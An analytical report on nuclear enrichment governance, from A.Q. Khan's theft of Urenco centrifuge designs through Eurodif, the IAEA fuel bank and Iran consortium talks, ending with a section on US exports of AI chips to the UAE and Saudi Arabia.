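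In September 1976 Veerman gave the parent company's directors a detailed account of his suspicions, with a BVD official present. The next year he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of state secrets. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority has since found it plausible that his reports led to the dismissal.

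Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had also warned his superiors while Khan was still at FDO. The working group dated his first warning to September 1976, and Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about the affair, found that Veerman's accounts of crucial events sometimes differed. An earlier warning might have stopped Khan from leaving with the designs. But even if the first warning came in September 1976, the company and the security service had a specific accusation less than a year after he left.

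The Dutch government first reported the theft to Britain and West Germany, its partners on the Joint Committee, in June 1979, after newspapers had published the story and Britain had asked for an explanation. In December, Lamont told Parliament that Britain had still not received a satisfactory reason for the delay. Tam Dalyell, the Labour member who had raised the matter, guessed that Dutch officials had been too embarrassed to admit the theft.

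Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later said that Khan escaped arrest because the Americans had twice told the Dutch to leave him alone, supposedly so that they could follow him. According to members who spoke in a Tweede Kamer debate in January 2006, the justice minister replied that he knew of no source for this. The criminal file on Khan has disappeared, probably in routine destruction, so the claim remains an allegation. If it is true, the failure to stop Khan was partly a choice by intelligence services, and that part had little to do with security at FDO.

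### From Amsterdam to Pakistan, and from Pakistan to Libya

Back in Pakistan, Khan set up an enrichment plant at Kahuta. The Dutch government sent a public version of its inquiry to parliament in February 1980. This version concluded that it had not been proved beyond doubt that Khan deliberately took secret data or gave them to a foreign power, but that Pakistan had plausibly acquired sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time in building a pilot plant. Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear power, describes the public version, which did not mention the 4-M, as heavily censored. The ministries published the underlying report only in December 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*.

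The courts did not settle the question either. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for trying to obtain secret centrifuge information. The appeal court acquitted him because it was unclear whether he had received the summons, and prosecutors decided in 1986 not to prosecute him again.

Pakistan had little industry of its own, so designs alone would not have been enough. Dalyell thought the most important thing Khan learned might be where to buy parts. Khan knew some of the firms that became suppliers. *The Khan Affair* (1980), by the US Embassy in The Hague, identified the Dutch company Van Doorne Transmissie as the source of more than 6,000 special steel tubes sent to Pakistan. FDO itself did business with Pakistan after Khan left. The released files listed in Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB* include a summary of these deals and Khan's letters to former colleagues.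 Dutch courts acquitted both companies in 1984.

Henk Slebos, a friend of Khan's from Delft, became one of his main European suppliers. Slebos later testified that Khan had asked him in 1977 for goods for a laboratory that would enrich fuel for a reactor in Karachi. This explanation should have raised doubts, because Karachi's only power reactor was a Canadian heavy-water design that ran on natural uranium. Slebos's former employer, Nico Zondag, said Slebos had once planned to fly to Pakistan with drawings of centrifuge parts in his suitcase. Zondag said he warned the security staff at Ultra Centrifuge Nederland, but they seemed unimpressed.

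Many of the purchases were legal. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines covered equipment made specially for nuclear plants, but a centrifuge plant also needs goods with ordinary industrial uses. An inverter, for example, changes the frequency of an electric current and can drive either a centrifuge or a textile-spinning machine. Britain began requiring export licences for inverters with an output between 600 and 2,000 hertz in November 1978, three years after Khan's departure. Dalyell argued that British officials would have understood Pakistan's interest in them sooner if the Dutch had passed on what they knew. According to Hansard, the Dutch government responded by preparing a stricter export list that would include technical documents for the first time.

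In October 2003 authorities seized the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying five containers of enrichment equipment to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear programme two months later. In early 2004 the Dutch government acknowledged "indications" that Urenco technology had reached Libya, Iran and North Korea, and Khan publicly confessed to selling nuclear technology to all three. Kernenergie in Nederland dates his admitted sales to 1986–1993, which would exclude the 2003 shipment to Libya.

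Khan took sole responsibility, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him. House arrest kept him away from American and IAEA investigators, so outsiders have never been able to test whether he acted without his government's approval. Dutch security failures had helped create a new exporter of enrichment technology whose exports Urenco's Joint Committee could not veto.

### Did joint ownership cause the leak?

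A purely Dutch centrifuge firm with the same subcontractor would probably have exposed the same Dutch designs, although critics of shared enrichment can cite Urenco as a case in which cooperation among trusted allies helped an outside country build nuclear weapons. A Dutch company hired Khan, a Dutch ministry set his clearance level and the Dutch security service vetted him. FDO may have been careless even before the treaty, since two Czech trainees could have had access to all its secret centrifuge research from 1968, according to Kernenergie in Nederland.

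Pooling designs among the three countries increased what Khan could take. Slijper and Mian report that the documents he translated in the Netherlands included material on the G-2, a German centrifuge, which a purely Dutch firm would have had little reason to hold. Some of the translation work was also needed because the project used three languages, and the English versions of the 4-M reports were presumably for the British.

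| Centrifuge | Country of origin | Khan's access | Pakistani machine it is thought to have influenced | Would a purely Dutch firm have held it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNOR and SNOR | Netherlands | Work at FDO | P-1 | Yes |
| 4-M | Netherlands | Research and translated reports | Possibly parts of the P-1 | Yes |
| G-2 | West Germany | Translated documents | P-2 | Probably not |

The links between European and Pakistani machines are experts' inferences. Stop Wapenhandel, for instance, cites specialists in the trade journal *Nuclear Fuel* who found that parts of the P-1 resembled the 4-M. If the inferences are right, the German contribution roughly halved the number of centrifuges a state needs to make material for one bomb a year, from around 2,000 P-1s to about 1,000 P-2s. These figures are based on the usual estimates that a P-1 produces 2 to 3 SWU a year and a P-2 about 5.

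On the other hand, the treaty system contained a rule that could have kept Khan out. Lamont said it had been clear from the beginning that nationals of a fourth country could see confidential information only with the Joint Committee's express agreement. The Dutch never asked for it for Khan. A national firm would have had no foreign partners with the right to refuse, but that right was of little use when the committee relied on each government to tell it whom the subcontractors employed. The committee did not arrange until 1979 to receive regular reports from the three countries' security authorities on whether people were following the rules.

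Joint ownership therefore doesn't seem to have caused the leak, but probably made it worse. It brought another country's designs within reach of a badly guarded subcontractor and left the other two governments dependent on Dutch vetting and candour. Slijper (2004), in a report for Greenpeace, blames security problems and help, both deliberate and unwitting, from Khan's former teachers and colleagues. All of that could have happened in a national programme. Separate British and German programmes, each with its own subcontractors, might also have leaked, but a thief in either would have found fewer designs.

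### No bomb among the members

Although the designs leaked, the members themselves kept their promise. This is limited evidence for joint ownership, because it comes only from West Germany and the Netherlands. Britain had tested a bomb in 1952 and did not need Urenco to become a nuclear power. The other two joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted inspections and had American military protection. They might well have stayed without nuclear weapons even if each had owned a national enrichment plant, as Japan has with its own.

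Shared ownership made a secret weapons programme harder to run. British, Dutch and German representatives approved the sites of major plants, their companies worked from a common research programme, and each government would have had much to lose by letting a partner cheat. A government that tried to take over a plant on its soil would have broken a treaty with two close allies. These are plausible reasons for restraint, but no member is known to have tested them by trying to make a bomb.

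The members also kept a great deal of nuclear latency. West Germany started with a promising design and a claim to one-third of a small industry. Germany now has a large enrichment plant at Gronau, near the Dutch border, and engineers who know how to run it. Urenco gave its members without nuclear weapons a secure supply of fuel, which removed one argument for building a national plant, but it also gave them most of the technical means that such a plant would have given them.

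### Black-box centrifuges

When Urenco expanded beyond its three founding countries, its governments did not give the new hosts the same access. In 1992 they signed a treaty with the United States to allow a joint venture there using the European process (preamble in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington*, 2012). Urenco's plant in New Mexico opened in 2010. In 2005 the governments signed the Treaty of Cardiff with France. According to its preamble, published by the UK Government, the French company Areva intended to use Urenco's process and had set up a joint venture with Urenco to develop centrifuges. Areva, whose enrichment business now belongs to Orano, built its new plant at Tricastin in the Rhône valley.

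The joint venture, Enrichment Technology Company, makes the machines for both plants. It supplies them as black boxes, so the operator only feeds in gas, draws off the enriched product and monitors the equipment. Even Orano, which owns half of the joint venture, does not get the technology. The arrangement is practical because modern centrifuges run sealed for many years without maintenance, so operators have no routine reason to open them. France's older plant belonged to Eurodif, a consortium that had already separated ownership from technical access in a different way.

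A black box prevents the operator and its employees from learning enough to build more centrifuges. An engineer who leaves the New Mexico plant knows how to run cascades, but should not know how to make the rotors that Khan studied. The arrangement would not have stopped Khan himself, since he worked for a subcontractor on the manufacturing side. Companies on that side still have to hold the secrets, and protecting them still depends on vetting employees and acting on warnings from colleagues, such as the photographer who reported Khan.

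A black box also does not prevent a host government from seizing a plant and rearranging the cascades to make weapons-grade uranium. The government would only need to know how to run the machines, not how to build them, and a commercial plant has enough capacity to enrich uranium for many bombs.

The arrangement has not been tested hard so far, because the United States and France both had nuclear weapons and other enrichment technology before they accepted it. Protecting Urenco's commercial secrets was therefore probably as important as preventing proliferation. The arrangement has also affected the two countries' wish to build their own machines differently. France replaced its old plant with Urenco centrifuges instead of developing a French model for the purpose. The US government has continued to pay for an American centrifuge, partly because Urenco's machines come with a promise of peaceful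 use and so cannot be used in its weapons programme.

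## Eurodif, the fuel bank and joint control of enrichment

The three Urenco governments own their enrichment plants jointly, but each plant is in a country whose government could take it over. In 1946 a group of American advisers proposed that no government own such plants.

### The plan of 1946

The advisers worked for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led the five, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, was their physicist. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) considered a scheme in which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would visit their plants, but thought it would fail. Producing power and making bombs require the same plants until a late stage, so an inspector would have to guess at the owner's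 intentions. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the engineers they watched, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers as police. Meanwhile, governments would go on building dangerous plants and suspecting each other. Acheson's committee agreed in its covering letter that an agency with only police-like powers over national programmes offered little hope.

The group therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would control uranium supplies and run every enrichment plant and every reactor that made large amounts of plutonium. Nations would keep the harmless work, such as medical isotopes and small research reactors. Inspection would become much easier, because any enrichment plant outside the authority would be illegal whatever its purpose. The group also wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that a government that seized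 the ones on its soil would not get far ahead of the others.

The plan required the United States to share what it knew. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts needed just to discuss the proposal might save an industrial country one year of a five-year bomb programme. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which set out the plan, accepted that international control would end the American monopoly sooner, but expected the monopoly to end anyway. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, although no such plan was in place.

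Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and refused to give up the veto. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission backed the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, so it lapsed. Baruch's additions made agreement harder, but the original plan would probably have failed too, since Stalin was already building a bomb and would have had to admit foreign managers to Soviet mines and plants.

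The world ended up with roughly the system the advisers had rejected, in which governments own the plants and the IAEA inspects them. International ownership survived only in a few companies, such as Urenco and its French rival, Eurodif.

### Eurodif: a share of the uranium but not of the technology

France founded Eurodif in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Its plant at Tricastin used gaseous diffusion, an older method than the centrifuge. Pumps push uranium hexafluoride gas through a porous barrier, and the lighter uranium-235 molecules pass through slightly more often. The two kinds of molecule have masses of 349 and 352 units, so one stage can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most

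√(352 / 349) ≈ 1.0043.

A gain of 0.43 per cent per stage is so small that the plant needed 1,400 stages. At full load, it used the electricity of about three large reactors. The barrier, which France had developed for its own weapons programme, was the hard part to copy.

France kept Eurodif's enrichment technology to itself. Its partners put up money and in return could buy enriched uranium in proportion to their shares. The Urenco partners, by contrast, pooled their designs, and each could have gone on enriching if the others had left. A Eurodif partner that fell out with France would still have held its shares but would have had no plant. But engineers in Belgium or Spain had no access to the barrier designs, so a theft like Khan's was much less likely outside France.

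Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran took over its 10 per cent stake. The shah was planning a large nuclear power programme. In 1974 he lent France's Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, which would have entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the output, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. The plant could produce about 10.8 million SWU a year, so Iran's tenth would have fuelled about nine or ten large reactors.

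Iran held its stake through Sofidif, a joint company with France. FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* lists the shareholders as France with 28 per cent, Italy and Sofidif with 25 per cent each, and Belgium and Spain with 11 per cent each. Iran owned 40 per cent of Sofidif, which gave it an indirect 10 per cent share of Eurodif. The Franco-Iranian agreement of 1974 also promised Iran five power reactors, training for its scientists and "access to the uranium enrichment industry" (Wikipedia, *Georges-Besse plant*), though in practice this access was financial.

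### The fuel that Iran never received

Eurodif began production in 1979, the year of Iran's Islamic revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power, and his government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Later in the 1980s Iran wanted either its uranium or its money back. France withheld the uranium, and the two governments disputed the loan until they settled in 1991. Iran got its money back and kept its shares, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later explained that the settlement gave it no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Areva, which then ran the plant, said in 2009 that Iran had never received "a single gram" of enriched uranium from France (Reuters, *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant*, 2009).

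Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif as proof that their country can't rely on foreign fuel. In October 2009, for instance, Iran's foreign minister objected to French participation in a plan to supply fuel for the Tehran research reactor, saying France had not kept its earlier commitments.

The history supports only part of this complaint. Tehran itself cancelled the contract and stopped the payments, but when it changed its mind, its shareholding in a foreign plant gave it no way to get the enriched uranium. Russia, a more recent supplier, has fuelled the power reactor at Bushehr since it started in 2011, through years of sanctions, and takes the spent fuel back. Iran's experience shows that supply depends on political relations with the supplier, and Iran can reasonably worry about that even though its only power reactor has had fuel.

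### Two tests for a joint arrangement

By 2004 the IAEA had discovered that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant, and Khan had confessed to selling the technology. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked a group of experts led by Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards, whether multinational arrangements could replace national plants. The IAEA published their findings in 2005 as *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (INFCIRC/640).

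The group judged each arrangement by two tests. "Assurance of non-proliferation" covers five dangers: that someone diverts material from the plant, that thieves take it, that technology leaks to outsiders, that a member runs a secret parallel programme, or that the host "breaks out" by expelling the foreign staff, leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and running the plant for itself. "Assurance of supply" depends on guarantees, price and back-up sources, and on freedom from monopolies and political conditions. The experts compared each arrangement with an ordinary national plant under existing inspections, and noted that doing well on both tests is hard.

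| Option | What a partner gets | Assurance of supply | Assurance of non-proliferation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantee from enrichment companies | Service from another company if its own supplier refuses | Costly idle capacity; the same few suppliers | Good, since no know-how spreads |
| Guarantee from a group of governments | A right to reserved capacity | Stronger backing, but still political | Good, for the same reason |
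| Guarantee through the IAEA | Supply if a contract fails for non-commercial reasons | Broadest backing, but the IAEA's board must approve | Good, especially if the partner gives up enrichment |
| Existing national plant under joint ownership | A share in the plant | Some say in how it runs | Foreign staff watch the host but may learn from it |
| New joint plant on Urenco's model | A share, and the technology | Strong | Know-how spreads; a takeover is harder to hide |
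| New joint plant on Eurodif's model | A share of the product | The host can withhold it | Know-how stays with the host |

The group was generous to both existing companies. It thought that close oversight of staff and technology on Urenco's model could make a unilateral breakout extremely difficult, though Khan had already exploited poor oversight. It credited Eurodif with restricting every proliferation risk by enriching in only one country. But that country already had nuclear weapons, so there was no danger that it would seize the plant to build its first bomb. The same arrangement in a country without nuclear weapons would look much less safe.

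### Why assured supply might replace national plants

A government that builds an enrichment plant usually says it fears losing its foreign fuel supply, and sometimes this is true. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then dominated the market, stopped signing new enrichment contracts because its plants had no spare capacity. It also made some existing contracts conditional, including Brazil's. The next year Brazil ordered a complete fuel industry from West Germany, including an enrichment plant. A credible guarantee of fuel would remove this reason to build.

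A small enrichment plant is also an expensive way to fuel a few reactors, yet it can easily be large enough to make material for a bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers let Iran run about 5,000 first-generation centrifuges. At roughly 1 SWU each per year, they would have needed some twenty years to enrich one year's fuel for a large reactor, but only about a year to turn natural uranium into enough material for a bomb. A country with one or two reactors therefore gives up little electricity if it buys its fuel instead of enriching uranium itself, and doing so makes its neighbours much safer.

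A guarantee would also make a state's intentions easier to judge. If the state can get fuel on fair terms and still insists on its own plant, other governments have better grounds for suspicion. This inference isn't conclusive, because a state may want an enrichment industry for prestige, jobs or bargaining power. Iran's nuclear sector employs more than 17,000 people, according to an Iranian official quoted in GPS Daily's *Uranium enrichment*, and a fuel guarantee wouldn't replace those jobs.

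Sceptics reply that the market already supplies most buyers. The IAEA's experts found that one Finnish power station had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies within two years. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in 2009 and then built four large reactors that run on purchased fuel. A new guarantee would add little for states like these. It would matter mainly to states that fear a political cut-off, but suppliers are most reluctant to give those states an unconditional promise.

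Belgium, Spain and the UAE never built enrichment plants, which fits the theory. But all three had close ties with the United States or its allies, so they might have stayed out of enrichment even without a shared plant. Nobody has yet shown that a fuel guarantee persuaded a determined government to give up a plant it had already started.

### The reserves in Kazakhstan and at Angarsk

In 2010 the IAEA's board decided to set up its own fuel bank. The bank is a supplier of last resort for member states that cannot get fuel from the market, another government or any other source, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, enough to fuel a large light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, for about three years.

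Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Norway, the UAE, the United States, the European Union and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation in Washington, pledged $150 million for the fuel bank. The IAEA expects this to cover construction and running costs until 2036. The uranium came from the French company Orano in October 2019 and from Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom that December. It is enriched to up to 4.95 per cent and can be stored for many years.

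A buyer must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which puts all its nuclear material under IAEA inspection. The IAEA must also have found no diversion and have no unresolved safeguards case against the buyer before its board. The buyer pays the market price in advance and may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the IAEA's consent. It does not have to promise to give up its own enrichment plans. The 2005 experts had thought IAEA guarantees would probably require that promise, along with acceptance of the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to sites and information. The bank's founders dropped the demand for the promise because many developing countries would have opposed it.

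No release from the bank is publicly known. The market may be working well, or the bank's existence may be enough to reassure buyers, but it is unclear from the record which explanation is right. The bank's conditions exclude the hardest case, Iran. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025, so Iran could not have used the bank even if every supplier had refused it.

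The bank also has physical limits. A company must still turn its uranium into fuel rods designed for a particular reactor. Few countries can do that, so a boycott by fuel makers would defeat the guarantee. Transport is another weak point, because Kazakhstan has no ocean port. The IAEA had to sign transit agreements with China and Russia, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation*.

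Russia keeps another guaranteed reserve at Angarsk in Siberia with IAEA approval, and Britain has given an assurance for enrichment services, according to NucNet. The Russian reserve holds about 120 tonnes. Angarsk also houses the International Uranium Enrichment Centre, which Russia and Kazakhstan founded in 2007 and which Armenia and Ukraine later joined. As in Eurodif, the shareholders can buy enrichment but do not learn how the centrifuges work. Everything stays on Russian soil and under Russian law, and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine makes Angarsk a poor example of supply free of politics.

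### Objections and replies

Many governments object that these schemes erode a treaty right. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, without discrimination. The article does not mention enrichment, so American officials have argued that it guarantees no right to any particular technology. Iran and several other states say the right includes enrichment. Supporters of multinational schemes usually answer that states would join voluntarily, and that a state can choose not to use a right. This addresses the legal objection, but it also means that the states that worry others most can decline to join.

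The charge of a two-class system is harder to answer. The treaty already separates nuclear-weapon states from the rest, and a ban on new national enrichment plants would also separate states that have plants, including Germany, Japan and Brazil, from those that don't. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) traces the debate largely to fear that a growing number of countries would acquire these technologies, so the pressure falls on newcomers. The 1946 plan avoided the problem by bringing American plants under international ownership too. The 2005 experts suggested that current owners could convert their plants voluntarily, but the nuclear-weapon states have not handed theirs to an international body, and until they do, the objection is largely correct.

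Joint ownership can also spread know-how. A partner's engineers may learn enough to build a secret plant at home, and the joint project gives them a good excuse to study the subject and buy the equipment. Suppliers can prevent most of this with black-box machines or by following Eurodif's model. The partner then depends entirely on the host, which brings back the fear of a cut-off that the arrangement was meant to remove. Back-up supplies from several countries would ease that fear, as long as the suppliers were not all subject to the same political pressure.

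The danger of seizure by the host depends on what the host holds. The Kazakh bank contains no centrifuges, and Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant. A government that had one could enrich the bank's whole stock into material for about 170 bombs. Each bomb would take only about 1,100 more SWU, less than a quarter of the work needed starting from natural uranium. Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s and is a sensible host, but the same stock beside a centrifuge plant would be a serious risk.

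A host could seize a joint enrichment plant, but the usual reply is that the seizure would be obvious, because the host would have to expel foreign staff and their governments would know. Other states would have earlier warning and a stronger reason to act than with a national plant, which has no foreign staff. This would not stop a host that is prepared to face the consequences.

### A regional consortium with Iran

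These arguments returned in 2025, when Iran and the United States began talks through Oman. In May, after the fourth round, the press reported that Iran had proposed a regional enrichment consortium with Saudi Arabia and the UAE (L'Orient Today, *To break the deadlock, Iran proposes a regional nuclear consortium*). Officials said the arrangement would be permanent and put international monitors on site, according to Iran International. But the Iranian government said that the idea had come from elsewhere, that Iran had responded positively and that nobody had yet approached specific countries (Ynet, *Iran open to regional nuclear consortium, but will maintain own uranium enrichment*). It also said that Iran would not stop enriching uranium at home.

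The United States and Iran disagreed mainly about where the centrifuges would be. The United States reportedly offered free fuel and a consortium outside Iran, perhaps in the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and Iran rejected this in June 2025. This report's only source for the offer's terms is *US Iran nuclear talks stalled over enrichment rights as Trump issues ultimatums* (2026), an unsigned item on an investors' site, so the details are uncertain. The US proposal would have made Iran a customer and shareholder, much as it was in Eurodif. Iran wanted to host the consortium, or at least to keep its own plant as well.

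A consortium inside Iran would bring foreign staff into the plant, and they might notice cheating sooner than visiting inspectors. It could not take away what Iranian engineers already know, and it might pass some of that knowledge to Saudi Arabia and the UAE unless their staff were kept from learning how the centrifuges work. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, objected that any centrifuges left in Iran could enrich uranium to weapons grade. He is right about the physics, so the scheme's value would depend on early warning of cheating.

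Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Responsible Statecraft argued afterwards that Saudi Arabia might fear another war more than being drawn into Tehran's plans, which would make a consortium more attractive to it. In February 2026, unnamed Iranian officials told The New York Times that Iran was preparing to offer a halt to most nuclear activity for three to five years, followed by membership of a regional consortium, according to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. Iran would also dilute in stages its 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Other Iranian sources told The Guardian that nobody had raised a consortium, according to VietNamNet's *Đề xuất bất ngờ của Iran về làm giàu uranium*. American negotiators demanded that Iran permanently dismantle its three main sites.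 The two sides met in Geneva on 26 February, and two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

Since then negotiators have argued mostly about the existing stockpile. In April Ali Nikzad, the deputy speaker of Iran's parliament, said that a consortium with American and Saudi participation was going to dilute 450 kilograms of uranium inside Iran, but that Washington had backed out (Iran International, *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says*, 2026). That would have been a much smaller job than running an enrichment industry. A memorandum in June required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). The memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz. In September Iran reportedly offered to send the diluted material to a third party (Harisi, *Iran offers uranium compromise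 as part of plan to break US deadlock*, 2026).

The latest reported plan would leave Iran with a national enrichment plant under inspection rather than a consortium. In November, Qatari and Pakistani mediators proposed that Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent on its own territory and readmit IAEA inspectors, according to unnamed sources of the Saudi channel Al Arabiya cited in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026). On 15 November, Iran's foreign ministry denied having held any recent nuclear talks (*Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately*, Sputnik, 2026). Five days later, foreign minister Abbas Araghchi ruled out sending enriched uranium abroad (*Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched uranium*, The Times of Israel, 2026). At the start of December, Qatar was still trying to restart the negotiations.

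## American AI chips in the Gulf

The United States has been helping two partners, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, install large numbers of American AI chips. In its talks with Iran, by contrast, it tried to keep centrifuges off Iranian soil. It has still had to judge how far to trust its Gulf partners and how much computing power to send them, even though chips are much less dangerous than centrifuges and neither partner is an adversary.

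### From worldwide caps to separate deals

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. The Biden administration later extended the restrictions to other countries, including some in the Middle East, but it also approved a large partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 (Winter-Levy, *The AI Export Dilemma*, Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a single system of export controls for the whole world. It sorted countries into tiers and capped the computing power that most of them, including the Gulf states, could import. Data-centre operators could apply to become "validated end-users", which would spare them a separate licence for each shipment. Small orders needed no licence. According to WilmerHale, the limit for these was over 1,500 H100s, more than twice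 the threshold in the rule of November 2026.

The rule also covered the weights of closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. Without that control, a company barred from sending chips to a country could have trained a model at home and sent the weights there instead.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Egan (2025) argues that the rule had already shown other governments that the United States could and would control their access to computing power. She also warns that worry about depending on American technology may increase demand for alternatives. Brazil reacted in much the same way to doubts about American reactor fuel in the 1970s.

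Since the formal repeal in November 2026, an American company needs no licence of that kind to copy a closed model's weights onto a server in Abu Dhabi, although it may need one for the chips that run them.

### The Abu Dhabi campus and the Saudi deals

In the same month that it dropped the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced two large partnerships in the Gulf. The UAE would get an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of power, and the United States would allow it to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan. Five gigawatts is roughly what the UAE's four nuclear reactors produce. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it would run about 2.5 million chips, or five years of imports at that rate. The Saudi announcement was less specific, covering more than $80 billion of cross-border AI investment divided among several agreements between companies.

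The export licences that followed covered far fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42's limit was 7 per cent of the half-million chips planned for a single year, although American companies can also import chips into the UAE under their own licences. These figures are upper limits and don't show how many chips arrived.

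The first large part of the campus is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. In April 2026 the American and Emirati governments held the first meeting of a joint working group on AI, The National reported.

At Stargate UAE, the American operators control the software, the user accounts and the logs, while the building, the power supply and many of the staff are under Emirati control. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the company would find it hard to refuse if the government wanted something from the site.

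Accounts of the UAE's position under the November 2026 rule differ. Holland & Knight write that advanced chips for the UAE now need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary lists new country-wide licence requirements only for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The two accounts may be compatible, because the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One group, D:4, has long included the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. If it still does, American officials are again deciding on most Gulf shipments one by one, as they did before 2025.

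The security conditions matter at least as much as the number of chips. The governments were still working them out when Egan wrote in July 2025. To protect a frontier model on such a site, the conditions would have to go beyond a promise not to re-export the chips and specify who may enter the server halls, who holds the administrators' passwords, whether the weights stay encrypted and who checks the tenants.

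### What a host could do with the chips

Winter-Levy interviewed officials, companies and analysts in the United States and abroad, including in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, and sorted their views into three strategies he calls control, diffusion and leverage. Supporters of control would share frontier chips and weights only with a small group of close allies, such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. They would exclude the UAE and Saudi Arabia, whose interests only partly match those of the United States.

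Their main worry is theft. Someone with physical access to a data centre can more easily steal model weights, training data and clues to the developer's methods. Winter-Levy cites the Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and took sensitive information, and he argues that this would be even easier in Saudi Arabia. He is probably right, but those agents worked for Twitter in California, so keeping the servers in America would not have stopped them.

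What a thief could steal also depends on how the site is used. A cluster that trains a frontier model holds the training code and every saved version of the model. One that only answers users' requests holds the finished weights. One that local companies rent for their own work may hold no American secrets.

The thief need not work for the host. Supporters of control think that Chinese spies can operate more easily in the Gulf states than in America's Western allies, and that the Gulf states' programmes for catching disloyal employees are weaker. Khan's theft of Urenco's designs, which lax Dutch vetting made easier, supports this concern.

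They also fear that a host government could seize the machines if it thought a major breakthrough was close. Winter-Levy compares this to Iran's nationalisation of British oil interests in the 1950s and Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956. He grants that such a seizure sounds far-fetched today, but says it will seem less so if AI becomes as important as some forecasters expect. The comparison is imperfect because an oil field or a canal keeps its value for decades, while AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years and need spare parts and software updates from abroad. A host would therefore gain most from a seizure if a few months of computing could decide something important.

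Less dramatically, a government might use its chips for purposes the supplier dislikes, such as surveillance of its own citizens, or move closer to China over time. If more countries had large clusters, more developers could also compete at the frontier. Winter-Levy notes that American and Chinese developers already have reasons to cut corners on safety, and with three or four serious competitors, each would have even less room for testing.

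### Why send them anyway

Supporters of diffusion think refusing to sell would push partners towards China. They point to American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign rivals grow. Customers who build their software on one company's cloud find it expensive to switch, so the first supplier in a market has a lasting advantage. According to industry sources, this was one justification for Microsoft's partnership with G42.

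While Saudi Arabia faced limits on buying American chips, it expanded its joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and invested in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. Supporters of control see this as a sign that the country is too close to Beijing to trust, while supporters of diffusion see it as a result of the American limits.

The diffusion argument is weakest in its assumption that China could replace the United States as a supplier. Winter-Levy wrote in 2024 that China could not make enough leading chips for its own needs and so was unlikely to export many. Chinese companies have since gone to some trouble to rent Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests that they still prefer them to domestic ones. But China could compete sooner for partners that only want to run existing models, because they can use less advanced hardware.

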